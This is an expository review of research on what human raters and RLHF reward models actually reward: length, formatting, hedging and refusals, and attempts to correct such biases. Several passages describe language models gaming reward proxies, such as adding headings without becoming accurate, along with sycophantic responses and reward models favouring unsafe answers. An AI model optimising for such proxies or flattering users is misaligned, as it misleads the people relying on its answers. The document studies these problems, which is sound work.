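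To make the edit less obvious, some raters can compare the original with an unrelated response while others compare the edited version with that same response. The effect of the edit is the difference between the two versions' win rates. This design is closer to how people normally compare responses, but it needs about four times as many comparisons to detect a three-point effect, about 8,700 instead of 2,200.

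Edits can also sound strange if the original text doesn't have the attribute. Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes. After two rewrites, the question became whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". A rater who rejected that question would probably be objecting to the odd wording rather than to negative sentiment. Reber and colleagues look for such cases by reading samples, and use only datasets in which the attribute makes sense throughout.

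Some attributes cannot change on their own. The extra words in a longer response may add facts, repeat earlier points or hedge. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' illustration of length, the original answer says that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health. The longer version mentions jogging, cycling and a daily minimum of 30 minutes, and says only that people "may experience" the benefit. People who reject such an answer may dislike the length, the unrequested details or the hedging.

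The instructions for the edit determine which attribute an experiment measures. Reber and colleagues point out that asking for a "more helpful" response differs from asking for one that is more helpful because it gives additional information. A result is easier to interpret if the researcher describes the edit itself, such as "adding a 50-word example", instead of reporting an effect of length.

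## Do raters' own accounts agree with the estimated weights?

If the accurate answers in a dataset are always long and the inaccurate ones always short, researchers can estimate only the sum of the weights on accuracy and length from raters' choices. To separate the two weights, they can also ask raters why they chose a response. Suppose the sum is 1 and raters say that accuracy matters four times as much to them as length. If the raters are right, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. But psychologists have long doubted that people know the causes of their own judgements.

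### How well do people know their own reasons?

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) is the classic statement of the doubt that people can accurately report what influenced their judgments. In one study, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

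In another study, students watched an interview with a college teacher who was either warm or cold. Those who saw the cold version disliked the teacher, and most also found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, although these were essentially the same in both versions. They insisted that the accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him, when in fact their dislike had made the accent and mannerisms irritating. A rater who prefers an answer for its accuracy might similarly come to like its tone and then give the tone as the reason for the preference.

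Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their judgements by asking themselves what would plausibly cause such a judgement. If so, people who never made the judgement should explain it just as accurately. Nisbett and Bellows tested this with a job application in which five details varied independently, such as whether the applicant had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants' reports of how the details had affected their rating of the applicant's intelligence correlated at 0.94 with the actual effects. For how much they liked her, the correlation was −0.31. People who had never seen the application, and only guessed what effect such details would have, were about as accurate as the participants on both ratings.

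If this is right, raters should report well on influences that everyone expects, such as correct facts, and badly on less expected ones, such as screen position. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their studies do not show how often people are wrong in general. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) called the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's article mixed, because it was widely cited but no empirical research programme continued its work.

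A more recent test found closer agreement. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes, and then report how much weight they had put on each attribute. The correlation between a person's reported weights and the weights estimated from their choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Some of this accuracy was easy to achieve, because about half of the participants in the home studies used only one attribute. Without them and any similar participants in the film study, the correlations were 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

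Morris and colleagues also paid observers to estimate another person's weights from that person's choices. The observers did worse than the people who had made the choices, so those people's own reports probably contained information that the observers could not get from the choices.

However, these participants chose between labelled lists of attributes, and the researchers had told them to pay attention to how they were choosing. A person comparing two chatbot answers sees only text and has to judge attributes such as factuality for themselves.

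### Visible cues and perceived qualities

Psychologists describe this kind of judgement with the lens model, which dates from the 1950s. In this model, people cannot observe a quality directly, so they infer it from cues they can see. A reader who cannot check an answer's facts may judge how informative it is by its length, its numbers or its confident tone. In a simple version,

perceived informativeness = a × length + other cues

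rating = b × perceived informativeness + c × length + everything else

A regression that includes length but not the reader's perception will give length a weight of a × b + c. If a is 0.5, b is 1 and c is −0.1, that weight is +0.4, but the reader may truthfully say that they like informative answers and find long ones slightly tiring. Both accounts are correct because the weight measures how ratings change with a visible cue, while the reader is describing the quality they inferred from it.

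### What people rewarded in PRISM

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses the PRISM dataset to compare what people say they want with what they reward. Before using any models, 1,396 participants rated how important various attributes of AI responses were to them, and the study analyses seven of these attributes. Each participant then held several conversations. At the start of each, up to four models answered the same prompt, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. This produced 29,347 scored responses from 21 models.

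The researchers measured 12 features of each response. Seven were meant to match the attributes in the survey, and the survey had not mentioned the other five. The regression compares answers to the same prompt from the same conversation, with a constant for each model and for each position on the screen. The table shows some of the weights, in rating points per standard deviation of the feature.

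| Feature | Survey attribute it was meant to match | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.56 |
| Similarity to the prompt | Helpfulness and relevance | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.93 |
| Coherence (no cut-off or repetitive text) | Good writing | +1.58 |
| Cautionary phrases | Safety | +0.05 |
| Numbers and capitalised words | Factuality | −0.51 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | None | −2.14 |

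Length had the largest weight, although the survey had not asked about it. But the median response was only 57 words long, and the responses came from 2023 models with a cap on answer length. A preference for 80 words over 50 is weak evidence that people would prefer 800 over 500.

The weights also depended on the prompt. The weight on length rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation increase in prompt length, and it was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in those about a subject the participant chose. On controversial topics, the penalty for refusals was 1.18 points smaller, and similarity to the prompt counted for 1.43 points less. A different mix of prompts would therefore have produced different average weights.

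### Did stated priorities predict the weights?

If people know what they value, those who give factuality a high priority should reward factual answers more than other people do. Chen and colleagues tested this by letting each weight vary with the participant's stated priority for the matching attribute:

weight for a participant = average weight + g × stated priority

Most people rated nearly everything as important (factuality averaged 89 out of 100), so the researchers measured each priority relative to the same person's other priorities. A positive g means that people who say they care more about an attribute also reward it more.

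The answer depended on how the researchers measured the attributes. They tried three measures:

- **A single text feature.** For factuality, this was the number of figures and capitalised words per 100 words.
- **A combination of all 12 features.** The researchers chose the combination that best predicted how participants had rated their preferred responses on that attribute.
- **Other participants' perceptions.** After each conversation, participants rated their preferred response on the seven attributes. The researchers averaged these ratings for each model, using one half of the participants to build the averages and the other half to test them.

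| Measure of the attribute | Average g across seven attributes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Single text feature | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Combination of 12 features | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Other participants' perceptions of the model | 0.85 | 0.23 |

These estimates come from one regression that includes all three measures. Stated priorities did not predict the weights on the text features, but they did predict which models a person would favour. Participants who put factuality first gave relatively high scores to models that other people had found factual.

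The most obvious explanation is that the text features were poor measures. A false answer can contain many numbers and capital letters, and this feature was almost unrelated to participants' judgments of how factual a response was. The zero in the table is therefore weak evidence that people don't know what they want. A study that measured attributes only through such features would have found a large gap between what people say and what they do, but much of that gap could have come from the measurements.

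The 0.85 also calls for caution because the third measure describes a model's general reputation among participants, not the particular answer on the screen. Models with a good reputation for one attribute usually had a good reputation for the others (average correlation 0.92), but general quality does not seem to explain the whole result. When Chen and colleagues removed the part that all seven attributes shared, g fell to 0.29 but was still clearly positive. When they deliberately matched each priority with the wrong attribute, the average g was about zero.

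Averaging over many people also removes a lot of noise, which gives the third measure an advantage over the other two. The first and third measures differed clearly in the statistical tests, but the combination of features could not be reliably distinguished from either. The researchers added this comparison after writing their analysis plan, so it was also exploratory.

### What the weight on length may include

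Participants judged longer responses to be more factual and to cover more viewpoints. Length was more closely related to perceived factuality than any other feature was, including the one designed to measure factuality. Part of the 5.56 points for length may therefore reflect how informative longer responses seemed.

This could happen in several ways. Longer answers may contain more facts, in which case length is a proxy for an attribute that the regression left out. Participants may instead assume that longer answers are more informative, in which case padding would raise an answer's score. Or they may like the longer answer for some other reason and rate it highly on everything, as the students did with the teacher. The data cannot distinguish these explanations, because participants judged the attributes only after the whole conversation, and only for the response they had scored highest.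 A placebo test could show whether padding alone makes an answer seem more informative.

The reasons participants gave for their choices have the same limitation. After each conversation, they rated how much each attribute had contributed to their choice. Someone who said they had chosen a response for its factuality usually also rated it as factual, with a standardised association of 0.55. With that perception held fixed, the association between a reason and the matching text feature was only 0.013. We can therefore learn from the reasons what people thought of the response, but very little about which words or formatting gave them that impression.

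### Requests for shorter answers

Participants also wrote comments in their own words, and Chen and colleagues used a set of rules to find requests about length in them. They found that 7% of participants asked at least once for shorter or more concise answers, and 24% asked at least once for longer or more detailed ones.

These requests agreed with the ratings. For each person, the researchers calculated the share of other conversations that contained a request for shorter answers, minus the share that contained a request for longer ones. Each standard deviation of this difference lowered the person's weight on length by 0.78 points. The result was similar (0.68 points) when they counted only earlier conversations, so it does not depend on comments people wrote after the ratings. Taken literally, the estimate implies that someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations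 would give length a weight of roughly zero, though few participants came close to this.

The seven relative priorities added no detectable information about the weight on length. This is perhaps unsurprising, since none of them mentions length, and a person who values factuality could want either a brief answer or a thorough one.

An independent reader agreed with about three quarters of the requests that the rules for finding requests identified, but the rules found only about a fifth of the requests the reader would have counted. Requests also had no detectable relationship with how the person had weighted length in the same conversation. One possible reason is that people sometimes complain about the length of an answer they have just rated highly.

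### Can we estimate one person's weights?

Participants differed in how much weight they gave to length. On a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spreads their scores, the average weight was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If individual weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of participants preferred shorter answers, other things being equal. The same person's weight also varied between conversations, with a standard deviation of 0.17.

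The study could detect that people differed in their weights, but it could not reliably estimate each person's weights. Participants had a median of six conversations. When Chen and colleagues randomly split each person's conversations into two halves and estimated the weights separately, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. Each half contained about 11 scored responses, which is very few for estimating one person's weights. Even in simulations where people truly differed by the estimated amount, the correlation for length was only 0.04.

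The reasons people gave were much more consistent, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.76 between halves. This doesn't make them more accurate, because someone who always explains their choices with the same plausible theory will be consistent whether or not the theory is true.

Personal information barely helped predict which response a person would score higher. A model with the same weights for everyone ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. Adding a person's comments from other conversations raised this by 0.13 percentage points, and no other kind of personal information did better. Using a more flexible model for everyone, with no personal information, raised it by 1.11 points.

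A single weight on which people strongly disagree is easier to learn. Raters in Community Alignment differed more in their preference for prose or lists than in any other preference. Movva and colleagues estimated a personal weight for this feature alone, starting from the average and adjusting it as they added each rater's conversations. After 16 conversations, this improved the AUC on the rater's other choices by up to 1.1%. When they had only a few conversations per rater, it helped to pick ones in which the responses differed most in their use of lists.

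People can also correct a model's guesses about their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues had about 900 people make 20 choices each, either between actions in moral dilemmas or between films. After each choice, some participants saw what the model had inferred about their preferences and could keep each inference, remove it, or change its strength on a five-point scale. The researchers then tested whether these corrections improved predictions of choices the model had not seen.

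| Type of correction | Dilemmas: change in accuracy (points) | Films: change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Change the strength | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Corrections improved predictions of participants' choices in three of the four cases, and helped most when the model had seen only a few choices. People's own accounts can therefore supply some of the information missing from a short record of choices. But participants preferred the corrected description of their tastes in all four cases, including the one where it predicted their choices no better, so a person's agreement with a description of their preferences is not enough to show that the description is right.

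### Do written explanations match the discovered features?

Some raters in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing. Movva and colleagues checked the features found by their sparse autoencoder against these explanations, which the method had not used. A language model judged that the explanation mentioned at least one of the pair's four most active features in 60.4% of 5,000 pairs, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. For example, one rater wrote that a list made a cycling route easier to read, which matched a feature for itemised lists.

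This is good evidence that the features correspond to differences people notice and can describe, but much weaker evidence about the weights. The language model had instructions to ignore direction, so praise for lists and a complaint about lists would both count as a match. The test also did not check whether raters mention features with large weights more often than those with small ones.

Active features would probably match more often even if the explanations had nothing to do with the choices. Suppose raters picked a response at random and then described something distinctive about it. They would often mention an active feature, because active features are by definition ways the two responses differ. If accurate answers usually have headings, a rater who chose an answer for its accuracy might still mention the headings, and this would count as a match for the headings feature.

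A stricter test would compare raters' explanations with their estimated weights, as Chen and colleagues did for length. If raters who praise lists in some conversations also give lists more weight in others, their explanations contain information about what they reward.

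## What does a reward model trained on bundled data learn to pay for?

Most reward models learn only from the texts and the raters' choices, not the reasons for those choices, so they may reward headings just because accurate answers usually have them. This does little harm while a reward model scores answers like those in its training data. The harm grows when a developer trains a language model to earn high scores, because the language model can raise its scores by adding headings without becoming more accurate.

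### What comparisons leave open

Suppose that every training pair contains an accurate response with headings and a wrong one without, and that raters choose the accurate one 88% of the time, a difference of about 2 in log-odds. A reward model that gives 2 points for accuracy and none for headings would fit these choices as well as one that gives 1 point for each.

These two reward models produce very different language models. Under the usual RLHF objective, the best language model gives each response a probability proportional to

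(probability under the starting model) × exp(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Take a hard question that the starting model answers correctly 2% of the time, and suppose that it uses headings in 20% of its answers, right or wrong. If β is 0.5, one point of reward multiplies the odds of an attribute by exp(2), or 7.4, and two points multiply them by 54.6.

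| | Starting model | After training on 2 points for accuracy | After training on 1 point for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 2% | 53% | 13% |
| Answers with headings | 20% | 20% | 65% |
| Wrong answers with headings | 20% | 9% | 56% |

In the last column, the most common kind of answer is wrong but has headings, a combination that never appeared in the training pairs. Real attributes seldom coincide perfectly, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's reward models did poorly at separating two attributes even when some examples had one without the other.

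Comparisons also cannot reveal a shift in reward that depends only on the prompt, since the shift cancels within each pair. Such a shift doesn't change the trained language model, because it multiplies the weight of every answer to that prompt by the same factor.

The scale of the scores does matter. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that two reward models can rank every pair of responses identically and still produce different language models. For instance, doubling all the scores has the same effect on training as halving β. A benchmark that checks only which response scores higher won't detect this difference.

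### Regressing the scores on attributes

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure what a reward model rewards. It compared two open reward models, one trained on the other's data plus HH-RLHF. GPT-4-turbo marked each dialogue in HH-RLHF for 19 yes-or-no features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the "target" features, which the training was supposed to teach, and the other 17 were "spoiler" features, such as eloquence and positive sentiment. The researchers regressed the reward scores on the features, with a constant for each prompt, and called each feature's coefficient its "feature imprint".

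The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the model that had not trained on HH-RLHF and 2.09 in the one that had. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry scale, an advantage of 2.09 corresponds to an 89% chance of winning a pairwise comparison. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Both regressions used the same texts and labels, so the differences must come from the models' scores. These differences don't show that the model trained on HH-RLHF rewards harmlessness itself, since it could be rewarding something that accompanies harmless replies, such as a polite tone.

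Revel and colleagues dropped any feature that the others predicted too well (a variance inflation factor above 5). This makes the remaining coefficients more stable, but each dropped feature becomes an omitted attribute, and the remaining features correlated with it absorb its effect. In bundled data, a researcher may want to tell the dropped feature apart from those same correlated features.

The later reward model gave the rejected response a higher score in 26% of pairs. Some of these cases may reflect noisy human choices. Where both reward models disagreed with the raters, GPT-4-turbo's labels matched the raters' choice only 34% of the time, compared with 86% where both models agreed with the raters.

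### Subtracting one attribute

A developer who finds that a reward model favours long answers might simply subtract the value of length. Lamparth and colleagues analyse this kind of correction. They start with a regression on audited data, a fixed set of prompts and responses for testing the reward model:

reward = g₁ × length + g₂ × confidence + g₃ × accuracy + remainder

They call the weights the reward model's linear reliance on each attribute. The correction is

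corrected reward = reward − g₁ × length

If the developer repeats the regression on the same data, the weight on length is now exactly zero and the other weights are unchanged. The reward model passes this test by construction, regardless of what happens when a language model trains on it.

A reward model's reliance on length can differ outside the audited data. Suppose it gives 1 point per 100 words up to 300 words and nothing beyond that. If all the audited answers are shorter than 300 words, the correction subtracts 1 point per 100 words. A 500-word answer will then score 2 points less than an equally good 300-word answer, because the correction penalizes words beyond 300 that the model never rewarded.

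Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the audited data alone can reliably tell a good correction from a bad one. In their example (the attribute names are mine), the true reward is accuracy, but the reward model adds up length, confidence and accuracy. The three are uncorrelated in the audited data. The correction removes length. The developer then trains one of four starting models, whose own answers differ in how length correlates with the other attributes.

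Rewarding length also increases whatever accompanies length in the starting model's answers, and the correction takes that increase away:

change in confidence = −(correlation of length and confidence) / β

change in accuracy = −(correlation of length and accuracy) / β

With β set to 1, the four cases are:

| Correlation of length and confidence | Correlation of length and accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
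|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the audited data are the same in all four rows, so any test on those data gives the same result for each row, even if it uses the true reward.

Confidence falls in the third row. This still counts as "bias substitution" because the definition includes changes in either direction, although the label suggests that the language model has replaced one bad habit with another. The theorem doesn't depend on the direction, since a correlation of −0.5 would make confidence rise instead, but readers of such a classification should check which way each attribute moved.

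The proof also requires the audited data to differ from the starting model's own answers. If the audited answers come from the starting model and β is known, a researcher can reweight them by exp(reward / β) to estimate what training will do. This works poorly when training favours answers that the starting model rarely gives. The theorem shows only that good and bad corrections can look identical, not how often corrections fail.

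Lamparth and colleagues' remedy is to train a language model with and without the correction, then compare the true reward and the other attributes in the two models' answers. They prove that this comparison is enough to tell the outcomes apart, though they define the outcomes by how the reward and attributes change. In practice, someone still has to measure the true reward and list the attributes to watch.

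### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues also tested a length correction during training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, against a leading open reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. They ran each version with four random seeds, then tested the trained models on TriviaQA, which asks general-knowledge questions with free-form answers, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

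| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Correct on TriviaQA | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence on TriviaQA | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct on MMLU | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

A higher AUC means that stated confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones. With the larger penalty, the language model's answers became shorter, but it was wrong more often and its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well. Training without a penalty had none of these effects, which is good evidence that the penalty caused them.

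The paper explains this as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. The results only partly support that explanation. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points without the penalty and by 43 points with the larger penalty, but 15 points of that 19-point increase came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. The researchers didn't test whether the reward model's scores depended more on confidence after the change.

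The result could also be overcorrection. The penalties were fixed in advance, not set to match the reward model's estimated reliance on length. Training without a penalty had lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, so there was little length bias to remove, and the larger penalty made answers 22 tokens shorter than before training. Under the paper's definitions, this counts as substitution because confidence rose by 4 points.

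The size of the effect is also uncertain. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy with the larger penalty runs from 29% to 52%, and the experiment used only one reward model, one language model and one set of training prompts. The stable MMLU score suggests that the language model kept its general knowledge, but MMLU answers were single letters, so the test could miss damage to written answers.

Length may also be bundled with flattery. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. After controlling for the model and the post, responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore encourage flattery, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

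### Length and hedging in current reward models

Removing hedges is an easy way to shorten an answer, and reward models may already favour answers without them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers. Adding this to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy at picking them by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five significantly favoured the direct answer over the hedged one.

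To test for length bias, the researchers gave each maths question a correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length, and a version of the correct answer that a language model had made more verbose. The verbose answers averaged 477 words and the original correct answers 171. A reward model without a length bias should choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often, whichever correct version it sees. An older reward model did better when the correct answer was verbose, but several newer ones did worse, sometimes scoring a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can create the opposite bias.

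Their own correction changes the reward model's internal representation of the text instead of its final score. They average the representations of verbose answers, subtract the average for concise answers to the same questions, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p for verbosity. They then remove that direction from the representation h of each new answer:

corrected h = h − (p · h) p

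Because both answers in each contrast are correct, the direction is less likely to include accuracy than one estimated from ordinary preference data. But a language model wrote the verbose versions, so the direction can include anything else the model changed when rewriting.

The correction reduced the biases for length and hedging without significantly lowering scores on the RewardBench 2 test. After the correction for hedging, reward models gave higher scores to direct answers on questions where they could identify the right answer, and to hedged answers where they could not. Removing a direction also reduced a bias towards answers in certain positions, but it did not work well for sycophancy or a preference for the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues suggest that these two biases are too entangled with other attributes for a single direction to capture.

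### Do published corrections survive optimisation?

Lamparth and colleagues tested this method and another published correction, which fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it. They had a small language model generate 64 answers to each prompt, then selected the highest-scoring answer under each of five reward models.

Subtracting the curve reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 across all answers, but raised it from 0.10 to 0.12 among answers to the same prompt. Selection compares only answers to the same prompt, so only the correlation within prompts affects the result. The correlation across all answers also reflects differences between prompts, much as a pooled attribute weight does.

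In length-adjusted comparisons with the answers selected before the correction, the new answers did significantly worse for two reward models and significantly better for two. All win rates were within two points of 50%. On maths questions, the largest change was one reward model's fall from 71.5% to 67.9% correct.

Removing a direction worked better, with win rates of 51.5% to 54.4% for four of the reward models but 46.2% for the fifth. Lamparth and Fein co-wrote both papers, so a test by an independent group would be useful.

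The same paper surveys 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. In five of them, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from the new tests. Another twelve reported an improvement in the trained or selected answers but did not track enough other attributes to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen did not isolate or measure the correction's effect on the true reward of the trained or selected answers.

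Lamparth and colleagues conclude that none of the 30 works reported the evidence needed to certify success. This conclusion is about what researchers reported, so it doesn't show how often corrections fail. The standard is also demanding, because researchers must list the illegitimate attributes and measure each one. The twelve works with improvements still provide some evidence that correcting can help.

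### Estimating the raters' bias

A different approach is to model the bias in the raters' choices while training the language model. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, extend direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. The developer declares an attribute that should not count, and each rater gets a bias parameter θ for it:

log-odds that a rater chooses A over B = r(A) − r(B) + θ × (attribute in A − attribute in B)

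Training estimates the rewards and the biases together, and the language model learns only from the rewards. If a rater biased towards long answers chooses the longer one, the bias explains part of the choice, so the pair has less influence on the language model. The pair has more influence if the same rater chooses the shorter answer.

We cannot tell from the choices how much of a shared preference is bias. Suppose one rater favours long answers by 0.8 in log-odds and another by 0.2. Length might have no real value, with biases of 0.8 and 0.2, or it might have a real value of 0.5, with biases of 0.3 and −0.3. Both accounts predict the same choices. Ferrara and colleagues prove that, when raters have enough comparisons in common, the choices determine the differences between their biases but not the average bias.

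This average can have a large effect on the language model. In theory, treating 0.5 of the preference as value instead of bias multiplies the odds that the model produces the attribute by exp(0.5 / β). With β at 0.1, that is a factor of 148, enough to raise an attribute from 50% of answers to 99%. Yet a preference of 0.5 means choosing the response with the attribute only 62% of the time when the responses are otherwise equal.

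Developers therefore have to choose how often the attribute should appear. They can aim to keep it as common as it was in the starting model's answers, or choose another rate, such as 50%. Ferrara and colleagues call this "a normative decision" that the labels do not determine.

To test the method, the researchers signed responses with first names that suggested a gender and a race, and simulated raters with known biases towards some of the names. Ordinary direct preference optimisation raised the probability of a favoured kind of name from about 50% to 96%. BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of that shift. When the researchers declared only one of the two attributes, the language model kept its bias on the other, and BA-DPO removed only part of the bias on the declared attribute.

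In the second test, on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 real raters, BA-DPO removed about half of the increase in length that ordinary training caused. Judged quality did not fall in either test. Removing the influence of the names was clearly right because they had no value by design, but nobody knows how much of the extra length in MultiPref was useful detail.

### Who decides which attributes are illegitimate?

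Each method depends on a judgement that cannot be made from the preference data alone. Revel and colleagues class eloquence as a spoiler, although raters may reasonably value clear writing. Ferrara and colleagues leave the choice to the developer. Fein and colleagues set more specific standards: extra words should not make a wrong answer beat a correct one, and a wrong answer should score higher with a hedge than without one. These standards allow length and confidence to affect the score in other ways, but they can only be applied to questions with known answers.

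Lamparth and colleagues call an attribute spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and the other listed attributes are fixed. Whether length is spurious therefore depends on the list. Length may have no value of its own once detail is fixed, but it will seem valuable if the list omits detail, because longer responses tend to be more detailed. The definition also assumes that each attribute can change while the others stay fixed, which is hard for features such as the number of headings in a very short answer. Applying it also requires the true reward, which developers don't have for most open-ended requests.

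Despite these problems, some biases are worth correcting. Ordinary direct preference optimisation is BA-DPO with every bias set to zero, so a developer who makes no correction assumes that raters have no bias. That assumption is plainly wrong for an attribute such as the race suggested by a name, and training can turn raters' mild preference for one race into a nearly certain choice by the model.

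Correcting for an attribute is easiest to justify when the attribute has no plausible value, because removing it takes away little that raters legitimately want. Correcting for length, confidence or formatting is riskier. For example, when Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on edited pairs, the models chose structured responses less often, although people liked those responses. For such attributes, developers can instead collect choices between controlled edits to try to separate the valuable part from the rest, or relabel particular choices that they have good reason to reject, such as a preference for an unsafe answer.

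A developer can also subtract only part of an attribute's estimated weight. Lamparth and colleagues recommend trying a range of fractions and measuring the true reward of the resulting language model for each. If subtracting half the weight on length improves the answers but subtracting all of it makes them worse, the full correction was too large. If every fraction makes them worse, the weight on length was probably also rewarding something useful.

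## What can an audit of feedback data establish?

A developer who cannot recover exact attribute weights still has to decide whether to train on a dataset, change some of its labels or collect more data. Weaker evidence is often enough, and some of it is available before anyone has chosen between the responses.

### What the responses allow a dataset to measure

Movva and colleagues find and name features without using the raters' choices, so a team can run that part of their method on newly generated responses to see which attributes vary within pairs. If an important attribute hardly varies, the team can generate responses that differ more in that attribute before paying raters to compare them.

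PRISM and Community Alignment gave raters the same instruction but can measure different preferences.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the responses | 21 models, working independently | One model, usually asked for diverse values |
| Main differences within pairs | Tone, style, willingness to answer | Topics, values, type of advice |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median conversations per rater | 6 | 26 |

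On a topic such as abortion, one PRISM response may give information while the other declines to. Raters' choices between them show whether they want an answer, but not much about which values they want it to reflect. In Community Alignment, one response may recommend luxury options and the other budget options, so that dataset is better than PRISM for studying values but worse for studying tone.

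Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* why they built Community Alignment this way. They asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between responses that reflected different values, and found wide variation within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all leaned towards secular values and personal autonomy. Only 15% of sets of four independently generated responses contained at least one that reflected traditional values, and 30% contained at least one that put economic or physical security first. Making the models' word choices more random did not reliably help. Asking a model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values" raised the shares to 60% and 53%.

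The researchers then tested whether this affects what a model can learn. Using PRISM's prompts, they had GPT-4o choose the responses that best matched a given value, such as traditionalism. Models fine-tuned on independently generated responses barely moved towards the chosen value, even when the responses came from 21 models. Models fine-tuned on responses from one model prompted for diversity beat the original in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o also judged these comparisons, so the experiment shows which preferences a model can learn from the responses but doesn't test whether people would like the results.

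Prompting a model for diverse responses can itself bundle attributes together. In the first turn of each Community Alignment conversation, three responses came from a prompt for diverse values and the fourth was the model's ordinary answer. If the ordinary answer seldom mentions sustainability, some of the 34-point penalty for sustainability could reflect a preference for ordinary answers. An auditor could test this by recalculating the penalty without the pairs that include an ordinary answer.

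### When the label depends on the generator

Some developers skip the raters and simply label the larger of two models' answers as the chosen one. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show what this does to attributes with no value. Suppose the larger model uses headings in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%. Someone who always picks the answer with headings, and flips a coin when both or neither have them, will match the label

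50% + ½ × (80% − 30%) = 75%

of the time, without knowing anything about quality. More pairs from the same two models won't change this.

Averaging over all prompts can also hide the problem. If the larger model uses headings on 80% of maths prompts and 30% of writing prompts, and the smaller model uses them on 30% and 80%, an even mix of prompts gives both models a rate of 55%. Headings then seem unrelated to the label, but a model that is also given the prompt can use them to predict the label correctly 75% of the time. An audit therefore has to compare the generators within each type of prompt.

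Curci and colleagues trained a small model, OLMo2-1B, on a dataset of responses from many models, ranked by an LLM judge. OLMo2-1B's average score on four benchmarks rose by 4.8 points. When they used the same prompts but took responses from only a single pair of models, the score changed by an average of −0.1 points across several such pairs. The judge may explain part of the gap, but taking responses from more models without a judge also helped most of the models they tested.

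Training on answers from a single pair of models can work. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models from the research institute Ai2, describes training on answers from a 32-billion-parameter model paired with answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The average benchmark score rose from 70.3 to 72.9. The larger model was far more capable, so the pairs contained a strong signal about quality along with any differences in style. A developer who wants to learn about a particular attribute should still have several models write answers both with and without it, on each type of prompt.

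### Relabelling unsafe choices on LMArena

LMArena voters disliked refusals (−31 points), so Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. The refusals were usually appropriate, and the other answer was often unsafe. The researchers then swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a small reward model on the altered data.

With the original labels, the reward model scored 8.9% on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. It had learned to prefer unsafe answers. After 1,000 swaps it scored 46.2%, so it still got more than half of the questions wrong. Its scores on other subjects, including maths and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error.

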